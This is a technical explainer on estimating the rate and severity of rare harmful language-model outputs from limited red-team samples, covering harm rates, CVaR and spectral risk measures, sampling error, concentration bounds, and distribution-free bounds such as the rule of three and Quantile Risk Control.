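# Estimating the risk of rare, severe AI outputs from limited red-team samples

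## What is being estimated, and from what sample

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. To red-team a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, testers send it prompts and collect its outputs. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides which outputs are harmful. The prompts and outputs together form a red-team sample. Before releasing a model, developers use such samples to estimate how it will behave in public use.

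Red-team samples are much smaller than the number of queries a model answers in use, so they can miss rare harmful outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, one in a million of which leads to a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. A test of 10,000 queries would have about a 1% chance of turning up even one.

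A service that handles a million queries a day is small by current standards. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million rate would mean about 2,500 harmful outputs a day. The audience has since grown, and OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

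### Two layers of chance

A language model usually draws its output at random from many possible ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on the next. Each such draw is called a rollout. Chance affects both which prompt arrives and which output the model samples for it.

For the second layer, Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a prompt x (written p(x) here) as the probability that a single rollout from x shows the behaviour in question. Angell and colleagues, who call the same quantity query-level risk, found that it can be small without being zero, since some prompts in their experiments produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more rollouts.

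The first layer needs a prompt distribution, which is the population of prompts that the estimate is about. This could be all the messages users send in a month, or all the attacks a given red-teaming program could generate. The harm rate p is the average of p(x) over that population, or equivalently the probability that a randomly sampled output to a randomly drawn prompt is harmful.

Very different models can have the same harm rate. Suppose every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand on model A, while on model B one prompt in a thousand always elicits harm and the rest never do. Both models have a harm rate of 0.1%, so a test that draws one output from each of many random prompts cannot distinguish them. Retrying the prompts that caused harm would distinguish them, because model A would almost always produce a harmless output on the second attempt, while model B would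 produce a harmful one again.

Evaluators also choose which prompts the estimate covers. *New Report*, a summary of guidance on statistics for AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, separates performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The second quantity is more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample from that universe. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats evaluation questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". Anyone who uses a red-team sample to predict deployment needs the second quantity, because the deployed model will receive prompts that were not in the test.

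### A running example

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 prompts at random from a stated population and samples one output for each. A judge then gives each output a harm score of 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. If 10 outputs score 1, the natural estimate of the harm rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

Because every output has its own prompt, the 10,000 scores are independent draws, each with a newly sampled prompt and a newly sampled output. If the evaluator had instead taken 100 rollouts from each of 100 prompts, there would still be 10,000 outputs, but only 100 draws from the population of prompts.

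The figure of 0.1% is only an estimate of the true rate. A second evaluator who followed the same procedure with fresh prompts might find 7 harmful outputs, or 14. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between the estimate and the true value if the whole test were repeated many times. For a simple average of independent scores, it equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. Here the standard deviation is about 0.032 and the square root of 10,000 is 100, so the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, nearly a third of the estimate.

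The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. If many evaluators each ran the test and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. With as few as ten harmful outputs, this calculation is only approximate. For a service with a million queries a day drawn from the same population, the interval corresponds to about 400 to 1,600 harmful outputs a day.

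### From the average to the worst outcomes

Every harmful output counts equally toward a harm rate, but many judges give graded scores. Angell and colleagues use a judge that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count an output as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. With graded scores, an evaluator may care more about the severity of the worst outputs than about the average severity.

The basic tool is the quantile. If higher scores mean worse outcomes, the quantile q(u) is the score that a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed, so the worst 1% begins at q(0.99). In finance, where outcomes are losses, this quantile is called value at risk. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail level α is the average score among the worst 1 − α of outcomes, so at α = 0.99 it is the average over the worst 1%.

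A spectral risk measure generalises both the plain average and CVaR. It is a weighted average of all the quantiles,

M = ∫ φ(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where the weight φ has to satisfy three conditions:

- φ(u) is never negative.
- φ integrates to 1, so that M is a true average.
- φ never falls as u rises, so that a worse outcome never counts for less than a milder one.

Carlo Acerbi introduced this family of risk measures. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) counts profits as positive, so its weights decrease where the weights here increase, but the measures are the same.

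With φ(u) = 1 everywhere, M is the mean. With φ(u) = 1/(1 − α) above α and zero below it, M is CVaR. A third choice is smooth. Dowd and Cotter (2011), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, study the exponential weight

φ(u) = a·e^(−a(1−u)) / (1 − e^(−a)),

in which a larger a shifts more of the weight towards the worst outcomes. For scores that follow a standard normal curve, whose mean is 0, they compute a risk of 0.28 at a = 1, 1.08 at a = 5, 1.95 at a = 25 and 2.51 at a = 100. CVaR at α = 0.99 for the same curve is about 2.67. For the running example the values are as follows.

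| Measure | Share of the weight on the worst 1% | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 0.001 |
| Exponential, a = 5 | 4.9% | 0.005 |
| Exponential, a = 25 | 22% | 0.025 |
| Exponential, a = 100 | 63% | 0.095 |
| CVaR, α = 0.99 | 100% | 0.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.999 | 100% | 1 |

In the CVaR rows, the worst 1% of 10,000 outputs is 100 outputs, of which 10 score 1 and 90 score 0, so their average is 0.1. The worst 0.1% is just the ten harmful outputs, so their average is 1. The same sample can yield scores from 0.001 to 1 depending on the weight, so a score is hard to interpret if the weight isn't reported with it.

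There is a trap in the CVaR calculation. Textbooks often describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the quantile. Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures*, offer that reading alongside a more careful formula, and for scores that vary continuously the two agree. They part company when many outcomes tie. In the running example q(0.99) is 0, every output scores at least 0, and the average "at or beyond the quantile" takes in the entire sample. It comes to 0.001 instead of 0.1, an error of a factor of 100. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, supply the definition that survives ties: sort the outcomes and average exactly the worst share, counting only as many of the tied ones as fit. (Expected shortfall is their name for what this text calls CVaR.)

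### Why finance adopted these measures

Banks had long relied on value at risk, which has two defects. It ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold, so two portfolios can have the same value at risk and very different worst cases. It can also rise when a bank pools independent risks. Suppose two independent loans each have a 0.7% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. The 99% value at risk of each loan is zero, but the pair has about a 1.4% chance of at least one default, so its 99% value at risk is 100. CVaR handles this case correctly. It is 70 for each loan and about 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 140.

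Sub-additivity, one of the axioms that define a "coherent" risk measure, requires that a whole never be riskier than the sum of its parts. Acerbi proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent if and only if the weight meets the three conditions above. Value at risk fails the third because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on anything worse.

Expected shortfall is the simplest tail-weighted measure in the family. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, adopted it in place of value at risk in its rules on trading losses, to capture "tail risk". The committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) traces the reform to banks' losses in the 2008 crisis. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) applied the same class of measures to the errors of predictive models in machine learning.

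Of the two arguments against value at risk, the one that applies best to model outputs is that it ignores how bad outcomes are beyond the threshold. Evaluators seldom need to add up the risks of separate portfolios, but they need to know whether the worst 1% of outputs is rude or lethal. Giving more weight to the tail can also change which option ranks higher. When Pandey and colleagues compared five simulated driving routes, the route with the shortest average delay (267, against 287 for another route) did worse than that other route under an exponential weight with a = 5 (379 against 362).

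Many weights meet the three conditions, and even a plausible one can give misleading results. Dowd and Cotter also derived the weight φ(u) = c(1 − u)^(c−1) from a standard "power" utility function, where c is meant to express aversion to risk. It meets all three conditions for c between 0 and 1. But for normally distributed losses, the measured risk falls from 1.93 at c = 0.1 to 0.10 at c = 0.9, so a user who is supposed to be more cautious reports less risk.

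### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How often does harm occur? The harm rate answers this, and in the running example the estimate is 0.1%.

CVaR and other tail-weighted measures describe how bad the worst share of outcomes is. This is a separate question from the harm rate only if the scores are graded. With scores of 0 and 1, every spectral measure is a function of the harm rate alone, as the table shows. Suppose instead that the judge grades severity, and two models each produce ten harmful outputs in 10,000, with all other outputs scored 0. One model's ten harmful outputs all score 0.19, while the other has nine at 0.1 and one at 1. The two models have the same mean and the same CVaR at α = 0.99 and α = 0.999. They differ only at α = 0.9999, where CVaR is 0.19 for the first and 1 for the second, and each of those figures is based on a single output.

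The "worst share" can be a share of outputs, ranked by harm score, or of prompts, ranked by elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues use prompts. They define "behaviour frequency" as the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and "worst-query risk" as the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Models A and B above have equal harm rates, but with a threshold of one half, the behaviour frequency is zero for A and 0.1% for B.

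Jones and colleagues use "aggregate risk" for the probability that a deployment of a given size produces at least one harmful output. For N prompts with one rollout each, this probability is 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(x_N)). If the prompts are independent draws from the population, its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a harm rate p of 0.1%, the chance is 63% for 1,000 queries and above 99.99% for 10,000. The risk depends on N as much as on the model, so a statement that harm is "unlikely" means little without the number of queries.

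The expected number of harmful outputs, Np, also differs from the probability of at least one, 1 − (1 − p)^N. Angell and colleagues approximate the second by the first in the footnote that contains their one-in-a-million example, and get 1. The approximation works only when Np is far below 1. At a rate of one in a million and a million queries a day, the model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, because some days have two or three.

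## How sampling error grows as more weight goes to the worst outcomes

In the running example, ten harmful outputs in 10,000 gave a standard error of nearly a third of the estimate. The ratio of standard error to estimate is the relative error, and for a harm rate it has a simple form. A single score of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives

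relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np),

where the approximation holds for small p. Since np is the expected number of harmful outputs, precision depends on how many harmful outputs turn up, and hardly at all on how many harmless ones surround them. Ten harmful outputs give a relative error of 32%, a hundred give 10%, and a thousand about 3%. An evaluator who wants 10% precision needs 100,000 outputs if the harm rate is 0.1%, and 100 million if it is one in a million.

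### The variance of CVaR

A CVaR estimate has more sampling error than an ordinary average of n(1 − α) observations, because the evaluator also has to estimate where the tail begins.

Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, review the standard way to handle this. CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + E[(X − t)⁺]/(1 − α),

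where X is the outcome, E denotes an expected value, and (X − t)⁺ is the amount by which X exceeds t, or zero if it does not. The minimum lies at t = q, the α-quantile. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the estimated quantile makes almost no difference to the estimated CVaR. In a large sample the estimator therefore has the same random error as a plain average of q + (X − q)⁺/(1 − α), computed with the true q. Its variance is

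Var((X − q)⁺) / (n(1 − α)²).

To expand this, write m for CVaR − q, the average excess over the quantile, and s² for the variance of X among outcomes above q. The excess is positive with probability 1 − α, and when it is positive it has mean m and variance s². So

- E[(X − q)⁺] = (1 − α)m
- E[((X − q)⁺)²] = (1 − α)(s² + m²)
- Var((X − q)⁺) = (1 − α)(s² + m²) − (1 − α)²m² = (1 − α)(s² + αm²)

and division by n(1 − α)² gives

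variance of the CVaR estimate ≈ [Var(X | X above q) + α(CVaR − q)²] / (n(1 − α)).

The first term in the brackets comes from the spread of outcomes within the tail, and the second from variation in how many outcomes land there. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.99, about 100 outcomes should exceed the true quantile, but one sample may have 85 and the next 115, and a sample with too many will give too high an estimate of the risk. The denominator n(1 − α) is the effective tail count, which has the same role here as n does for an average.

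*Variance of the CTE Estimator* (Manistre and Hancock, 2005) derived a formula of this kind for large samples, and actuaries have used one since. CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is the insurance name for CVaR. The formula requires that outcomes vary continuously near q and that the squared excess have a finite average. The first condition can fail for yes/no scores and the second for very heavy tails.

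### Light and heavy tails compared

Two standard loss distributions show how much the shape of the tail matters. Exponential losses with mean 1 exceed x with probability e^(−x). Pareto losses with tail exponent 3 are at least 1 and exceed x with probability x^(−3), so very large losses are much more common than with exponential ones.

When an exponential loss exceeds any threshold, the excess is also exponential, with mean 1 and variance 1. The CVaR is therefore q + 1, where q = ln(1/(1 − α)), and the variance of the estimate is (1 + α)/(n(1 − α)). For Pareto losses, q = (1 − α)^(−1/3), and losses above q follow the original distribution scaled up by a factor of q. The CVaR is 1.5q, the variance of losses above q is 0.75q², and the variance of the estimate is q²(0.75 + 0.25α)/(n(1 − α)). For n = 10,000, these formulas give the following.

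| Measure | Effective tail count | Exponential: true value | Exponential: relative error | Pareto: true value | Pareto: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 0.6% |
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 500 | 4.00 | 1.6% | 4.07 | 3.0% |
| CVaR, α = 0.99 | 100 | 5.61 | 2.5% | 6.96 | 6.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.999 | 10 | 7.91 | 5.7% | 15.0 | 21% |

From α = 0.95 to α = 0.999, the tail count falls by a factor of 50, which multiplies the sampling error by about 7 (the square root of 50) if nothing else changes. The Pareto error rises by that full factor, from 3.0% to 21%, because the spread of losses beyond the quantile grows in proportion to the quantile. The exponential error rises less than fourfold because the spread beyond the quantile stays at 1 while CVaR nearly doubles, so a given absolute error is a smaller fraction of CVaR.

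To estimate CVaR at α = 0.999 within 5%, an evaluator needs about 12,800 exponential losses or about 178,000 Pareto losses. The average, however, is easier to estimate for the Pareto losses, because most of them lie close to 1. An evaluator who looked only at the error bar on the average would therefore misjudge which tail is harder to estimate.

A harm score that runs from 0 to 1 cannot have a Pareto tail, so the Pareto column applies to harms without a ceiling, such as money lost or people affected. A capped scale limits sampling error partly because it gives bad and catastrophic outputs the same top score.

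With heavy tails, a change to a single observation can also distort the estimate badly. At α = 0.999, each of the ten tail observations carries a tenth of the total weight, compared with a ten-thousandth in the mean. Bartl and Eckstein (2024) criticise the usual estimator for this sensitivity in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*. They propose a replacement and prove that, under minimal assumptions, it achieves the accuracy given by the large-sample formula at every sample size. But in general no estimator can be more accurate than the formula allows, so the 21% would remain.

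Once α is high enough, raising it further doesn't change the estimate. With 10,000 outcomes, the estimate is the sample maximum for every α from 0.9999 upwards. If losses have no ceiling, the true CVaR keeps growing as α approaches 1, so the gap between the estimate and the true value has no limit. Brazauskas, Jones and colleagues (2008) show in *Estimating conditional tail expectation with actuarial applications in view* that the estimate converges to the true value at any fixed α as the sample grows, but not uniformly over all α.

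### Any spectral weight

The same reasoning applies to every weighting function φ. An evaluator sorts the n outcomes and gives the i-th smallest a weight equal to the area under φ between (i − 1)/n and i/n.

If an outcome at rank u rises by a small amount, the estimate rises by φ(u)/n times that amount. The effect of one whole outcome x comes from adding up these slopes on the way to x. For losses that are never negative this gives

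h(x) = ∫ φ(F(y)) dy, with y running from 0 to x,

where F(y) is the probability that a loss is at most y. In a large sample the estimator has the random error of a plain average of h(X), so its variance is Var(h(X))/n. For CVaR, h has slope zero below q and slope 1/(1 − α) above it, which leads back to (X − q)⁺/(1 − α). Written out in full,

Var(h(X)) = ∫∫ φ(F(x)) φ(F(y)) [F(min(x, y)) − F(x)F(y)] dx dy.

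Brazauskas and colleagues state this double integral for CVaR, and also show how to estimate it by replacing F with the observed proportions.

Effective sample size is a quick heuristic that avoids the integral in the full formula. Survey statisticians use it to adjust the number of observations for uneven weights, and here it is n/∫φ². For CVaR, this is exactly n(1 − α). For the exponential weight of steepness a, ∫φ² is close to a/2, so the effective sample size is about 2n/a. The table lists it beside the errors from the full formula, again for n = 10,000.

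| Steepness a | Heuristic count | Relative error, exponential losses | Relative error, Pareto losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 4,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 800 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 200 | 2.3% | 6.6% |

A simulation by Pandey and colleagues agrees with the first row. They drew 10,000 exponential losses with mean 100, computed the spectral measure at a = 5, and repeated this a thousand times. Their standard error was 2.47, and the formula gives 2.45. (For losses with mean 5 it gives 0.12, where their table has 1.21, presumably a misplaced decimal point.)

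The heuristic is less reliable for heavy tails. At a = 100 it gives 200 observations, twice the count for CVaR at α = 0.99, yet the Pareto errors are almost the same, 6.6% and 6.7%. With Pareto losses, the few worst outcomes cause most of the error, and both measures give the very worst outcome 100 times the weight it would have in a plain average.

### When the variance is infinite

Some weight functions are unbounded. Suppose that near u = 1 the weight φ(u) grows like (1 − u)^(−r) and the quantile q(u) like (1 − u)^(−ξ), where ξ is the tail index. For Pareto losses with exponent 3, ξ is 1/3, and for exponential losses it is zero. The measure is the integral of φ(u)q(u), which behaves like the integral of (1 − u)^(−(r+ξ)), so it is finite only if r + ξ is below 1.

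At the u-quantile, h also grows like (1 − u)^(−(r+ξ)), so its square grows like (1 − u)^(−2(r+ξ)). The integral of that square, and therefore the large-sample variance, is finite only if r + ξ is below 1/2. When r + ξ is between 1/2 and 1, the quantity being estimated is well defined, but the estimator's large-sample variance is infinite. The variance at a fixed sample size n may still be finite, but it shrinks more slowly than 1/n as n grows, and the usual error formula no longer applies.

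CVaR and the exponential weight both have r = 0, so the condition becomes ξ < 1/2, or a Pareto exponent above 2. The power weight that Dowd and Cotter examined, φ(u) = c(1 − u)^(c−1), has r = 1 − c. For Pareto losses with exponent 3, the measure is finite for c above 1/3, but the variance formula is finite only for c above 5/6. At c = 1/2, r + ξ is 5/6 and the typical error shrinks like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many observations. For exponential losses, the variance formula becomes infinite once c drops to 1/2.

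The infinite variance is easy to overlook because any finite sample has a finite sample variance. Software will print an ordinary-looking standard error, but it won't stabilize as the sample grows. If scores are capped at 1 and the weight has a maximum, the variance is always finite.

### Yes/no scores

Tail weighting works differently when the judge only returns 0 or 1. The worst 1 − α of outputs then contains all the harmful ones, as long as they fit, and harmless ones for the rest. So

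CVaR = min(1, p/(1 − α)).

Up to the point where it reaches 1, CVaR is the harm rate multiplied by a known constant. The standard error grows by the same constant, and the relative error does not change. In the running example:

| Measure | Estimate | Standard error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.001 | 0.00032 | 32% |
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0063 | 32% |
| CVaR, α = 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 32% |
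| CVaR, α = 0.999 | 1 | formula does not apply | formula does not apply |

The effective tail count overstates the precision for yes/no scores. At α = 0.99 it is 100, which would suggest a relative error near 10%, but 90 of those outputs score 0 and the precision depends on the ten that score 1. With smooth weights, for any φ that never falls as outcomes get worse, the relative error for yes/no scores is at most that of the harm rate. At a = 100 it is 30%, compared with 32% for the harm rate. Reweighting barely changes the relative error here, although a reader may find a score of 0.1 more alarming than a harm rate of 0.1%.

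At α = 0.999, the CVaR estimate just reaches its maximum of 1. A repeat of the test with 14 harmful outputs would still give 1, while one with 7 would give 0.7. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the true CVaR is 1, so any error in the estimate is downward, and the estimate averages about 0.87 over repeated tests. This is an extreme case of a general bias. The CVaR estimate is the minimum over thresholds of a sample average, and the expected value of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the expected values, so on average the standard estimator never overstates the risk. CVaR is also 1 for any model whose harm rate exceeds 1 − α, so a bad model and a much worse one can get the same value.

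Graded scores that are mostly zero fall between the two cases. If harmful outputs occur at rate p and their scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the relative error of the average score is about √((1 + σ²/μ²)/(np)). CVaR has the same relative error as long as the harmful outputs fit inside the tail. In the earlier example, one model has ten scores of 0.19 and the other has nine of 0.1 and one of 1. Both have the same CVaR at α = 0.99, but its estimated relative error is 32% for the first and 55% for the second, because a single output accounts for more than half of the second model's total score.

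### Published concentration bounds

The variance formulas apply to large samples, but a concentration bound holds at every sample size. It limits the probability that the estimate differs from the true value by more than ε. Most of these bounds shrink exponentially as n grows. They differ in what they assume about the losses and in how fast they weaken as α approaches 1.

For scores between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) proves an inequality whose main terms depend on n(1 − α), the effective tail count. Earlier bounds by Brown (2007) and by Wang and Gao (2010) used the full range of the scores. The 2020 bound uses CVaR itself instead, so it tightens when risk is low. With 10,000 outputs and an estimated CVaR of 0.1 at α = 0.99, the inequality allows a true CVaR of up to 0.31 at 95% confidence.

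When losses have no upper limit, an error bound needs an assumption about the tail. In their main case, Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, assume that losses are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large losses become rare at least as fast as under a normal curve. Their proof uses the average gap between the quantiles of the sample and those of the true distribution. If the weight φ never exceeds K, the estimate of a spectral measure is wrong by at most K times that gap. The gap is rarely much larger than a multiple of 1/√n, so the probability of an error above ε falls like exp(−c·nε²/K²) for some constant c. For CVaR, K is 1/(1 − α), so the exponent becomes −c·n(1 − α)²ε². They prove a similar result for sub-exponential losses, whose tails may be as heavy as an exponential curve, but only for errors above a minimum size of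 order 1/((1 − α)√n).

Pandey and colleagues obtain the same dependence on the largest weight, but under stricter conditions. For losses with an upper limit, their simplest theorem requires a probability density that stays above some positive level and a weight that has no jumps. They treat CVaR separately.

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, handle heavy tails with an estimator that discards observations above a cut-off, which rises as the sample grows. They assume only that the average of |X|^b is below a known limit for some b above 1 and at most 2. The exponent becomes n((1 − α)ε)^(b/(b−1)). This method is awkward for red-teaming because the evaluator must know the limit in advance and the discarded observations are the most severe ones.

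| Assumption about losses | Exponent, up to constants | Increase in n when 1 − α falls tenfold, for the same ε |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 (Mhammedi and colleagues) | n(1 − α)ε² | 10 times |
| Sub-Gaussian (Prashanth and Bhat) | n(1 − α)²ε² | 100 times |
| Heavy-tailed, b = 2 (Prashanth and colleagues) | n(1 − α)²ε² | 100 times |
| Heavy-tailed, b = 1.5 (Prashanth and colleagues) | n(1 − α)³ε³ | 1,000 times |

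The squared 1 − α in the sub-Gaussian row is probably an artifact of the proofs. For exponential losses, the large-sample variance grows only tenfold when 1 − α falls tenfold, and Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the square can be removed from their bounds for losses with no upper limit.

These bounds are of limited use for computing an interval for an actual score. Several contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, such as its density near the quantile. Where the constants are explicit, they are large. For standard normal losses with n = 10,000 and α = 0.99, the sub-Gaussian bound of Mhammedi and colleagues allows the estimate to fall up to about 3.3 below the true CVaR of 2.67 at 95% confidence, while the large-sample standard error is 0.046.

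*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that the estimate is too high, but an evaluator worried about missing a danger needs a bound on the probability that it is too low. The paper's CVaR bounds assume a light tail. Its quantile bounds need no assumption about the tail, because how bad outcomes get beyond the quantile doesn't affect where the quantile lies. Some CVaR bounds hold for any distribution of scores with a known upper limit.

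### Intervals when few observations lie in the tail

Most evaluators would use the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. Brazauskas and colleagues tested CVaR intervals, apparently of this type, on simulated losses. They drew 10,000 samples per setting, repeated this ten times, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

| α | Sample size | Effective tail count | Coverage, exponential losses | Coverage, Pareto losses (exponent 3) |
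|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 61% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 84% | 76% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 12.5 | 89% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 92% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 250 | 50 | 93% | 89% |

They describe coverage as "reasonably close" to 95% from a sample size of 250. That seems generous for the Pareto losses at α = 0.95, where the interval misses the true value 18% of the time instead of 5%. The number of tail observations is a better guide to coverage than the sample size. Even 50 tail observations were not quite enough for Pareto losses, and the running example has only ten at α = 0.999.

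The intervals fail because most small samples contain none of the rare, very large losses. The estimated CVaR and its standard error are then both too low, so the interval sits too low and is too short. When Brazauskas and colleagues instead used the correct family of distributions and estimated only its parameter, coverage was at least 89% in every setting, even with 20 observations. Evaluators of language models have no such family to rely on. If they assume the wrong one, the interval may be short and still miss the true CVaR.

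The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no variance formula. An evaluator draws n outcomes at random from the sample, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed scores estimates the sampling error. Brazauskas and colleagues describe how to bootstrap CVaR but do not include the method in their simulations.

The bootstrap works well for an average over many comparable outcomes, but it is limited in the tail because no resample can contain an outcome worse than the worst one observed. Suppose the true harm rate is one in 10,000 and the evaluator draws 10,000 outputs. There is a 37% chance that none is harmful, in which case every resample contains only harmless outputs and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. A nominal 95% interval built this way therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time, however many resamples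 the evaluator draws.

Graded losses have the same problem. At α = 0.9999 and n = 10,000, the CVaR estimate is the largest observed loss. About 63% of resamples include that loss and return the same estimate, and the others return a smaller one. For Pareto losses with exponent 3, the true CVaR is about 32, and the largest of 10,000 losses falls below that in 74% of samples. In all of those samples, an interval whose limits are taken from the resampled estimates lies entirely below the true CVaR, so its coverage is at most 26%. For exponential losses, the maximum coverage is 31%. The interval proposed by Brazauskas and colleagues, which adds the typical resampled deviation on both sides of the estimate, can extend above the sample maximum, but its width still comes from the gaps between the few largest losses in the sample.

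## What can be guaranteed without assuming the shape of the tail

When a sample contains no harmful outputs, the bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0. The sample still limits how high the harm rate can be. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, and an evaluator can rule out any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

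p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of n independently sampled outputs is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 10,000 harmless outputs the upper bound is 0.03%, so a service with a million queries a day could still produce 300 harmful outputs a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million outputs with none harmful.

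The rule is a distribution-free bound, which is a confidence bound that holds whatever the shape of the outcome distribution. It still requires independent draws from the stated population and a judge who makes no mistakes.

Evaluators can lose precision by adding such bounds together. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 outputs for ten kinds of harm and finds none. The rule of three gives each kind an upper bound of 0.03%, and the ten bounds add up to 0.3%. But the sample contains no harm of any kind, so applying the rule once to all ten together gives a bound of 0.03%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine rule-of-three bounds.

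### From a count to a tail score

The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) applies the same reasoning to any number of harmful outputs. Its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number or more is 2.5%. For 10 harmful outputs in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.00184, compared with 0.0004 to 0.0016 under the earlier approximation. The exact interval extends further above the estimate than below it, and its coverage is at least 95% at every sample size.

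With yes/no scores, CVaR is min(1, p/(1 − α)). This never falls as p rises, so an evaluator can bound CVaR by applying the formula to the two ends of the interval for p. CVaR lies between 0.048 and 0.184 at α = 0.99, and between 0.48 and 1 at α = 0.999.

Graded scores raise a harder problem, because the worst outcome may be missing from the sample. Take scores between 0 and 1, and suppose that all n observed scores are 0. The model might nevertheless produce an output with a score of 1 at a rate just below 3/n, and a sample of n would miss it slightly more than 5% of the time. A bound with 95% confidence therefore has to cover this case. The CVaR of such a model is its harm rate divided by 1 − α, so no valid bound can be lower than

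3/(n(1 − α)).

If the scale has a different maximum, the floor is the share of that maximum that the bound must allow. The floor also applies to samples with higher scores, as long as the bound never falls when a score rises. The floor's denominator is the effective tail count, and once that count is 3 or less, the floor reaches the maximum score and the sample cannot rule out even the worst possible CVaR.

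How close a method comes to this floor depends on how it treats the tail. A common method draws a band around the observed distribution. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that, at every score, the observed proportion of outcomes at or below that score exceeds the true proportion by no more than

√(ln(20)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 this is 0.0122, so the band allows up to 1.22% of all outputs to have the maximum score without appearing in the sample. Those outputs could make up the entire worst 1%, so the bound on CVaR at α = 0.99 is 1 even if every observed score is 0. The table gives the bounds for such a sample.

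| α | Effective tail count | Lowest valid bound on CVaR | Bound from the DKW band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.9997 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The DKW band needs more than about 15,000 outputs to give any information about CVaR at α = 0.99, and more than 1.5 million at α = 0.999. The floor would allow some information starting at 300 outputs for α = 0.99 and 3,000 for α = 0.999.

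### Quantile Risk Control

The DKW band has the same width everywhere, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where observed proportions vary most. For 10,000 outcomes, the true proportion below the middle observation has a standard deviation of about 0.005, compared with about 0.0001 for the proportion below the largest observation.

Snell and colleagues take advantage of this difference in their method, Quantile Risk Control, which works as follows.

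1. Sort the n scores. If scores vary continuously, the true proportion of outcomes below the i-th smallest score behaves like the i-th smallest of n random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This holds for every distribution, which is why the method needs no assumption about shape.
2. Find lower limits b₁, …, b_n for these proportions that all hold together with 95% probability.
3. Build the worst distribution that these limits allow. Between two neighbouring scores, the proportion stays at the lower limit, and the remaining share 1 − b_n goes to the maximum score.
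4. Compute CVaR, or any other weighted average of quantiles, for this distribution. With 95% confidence, the true value is no higher.

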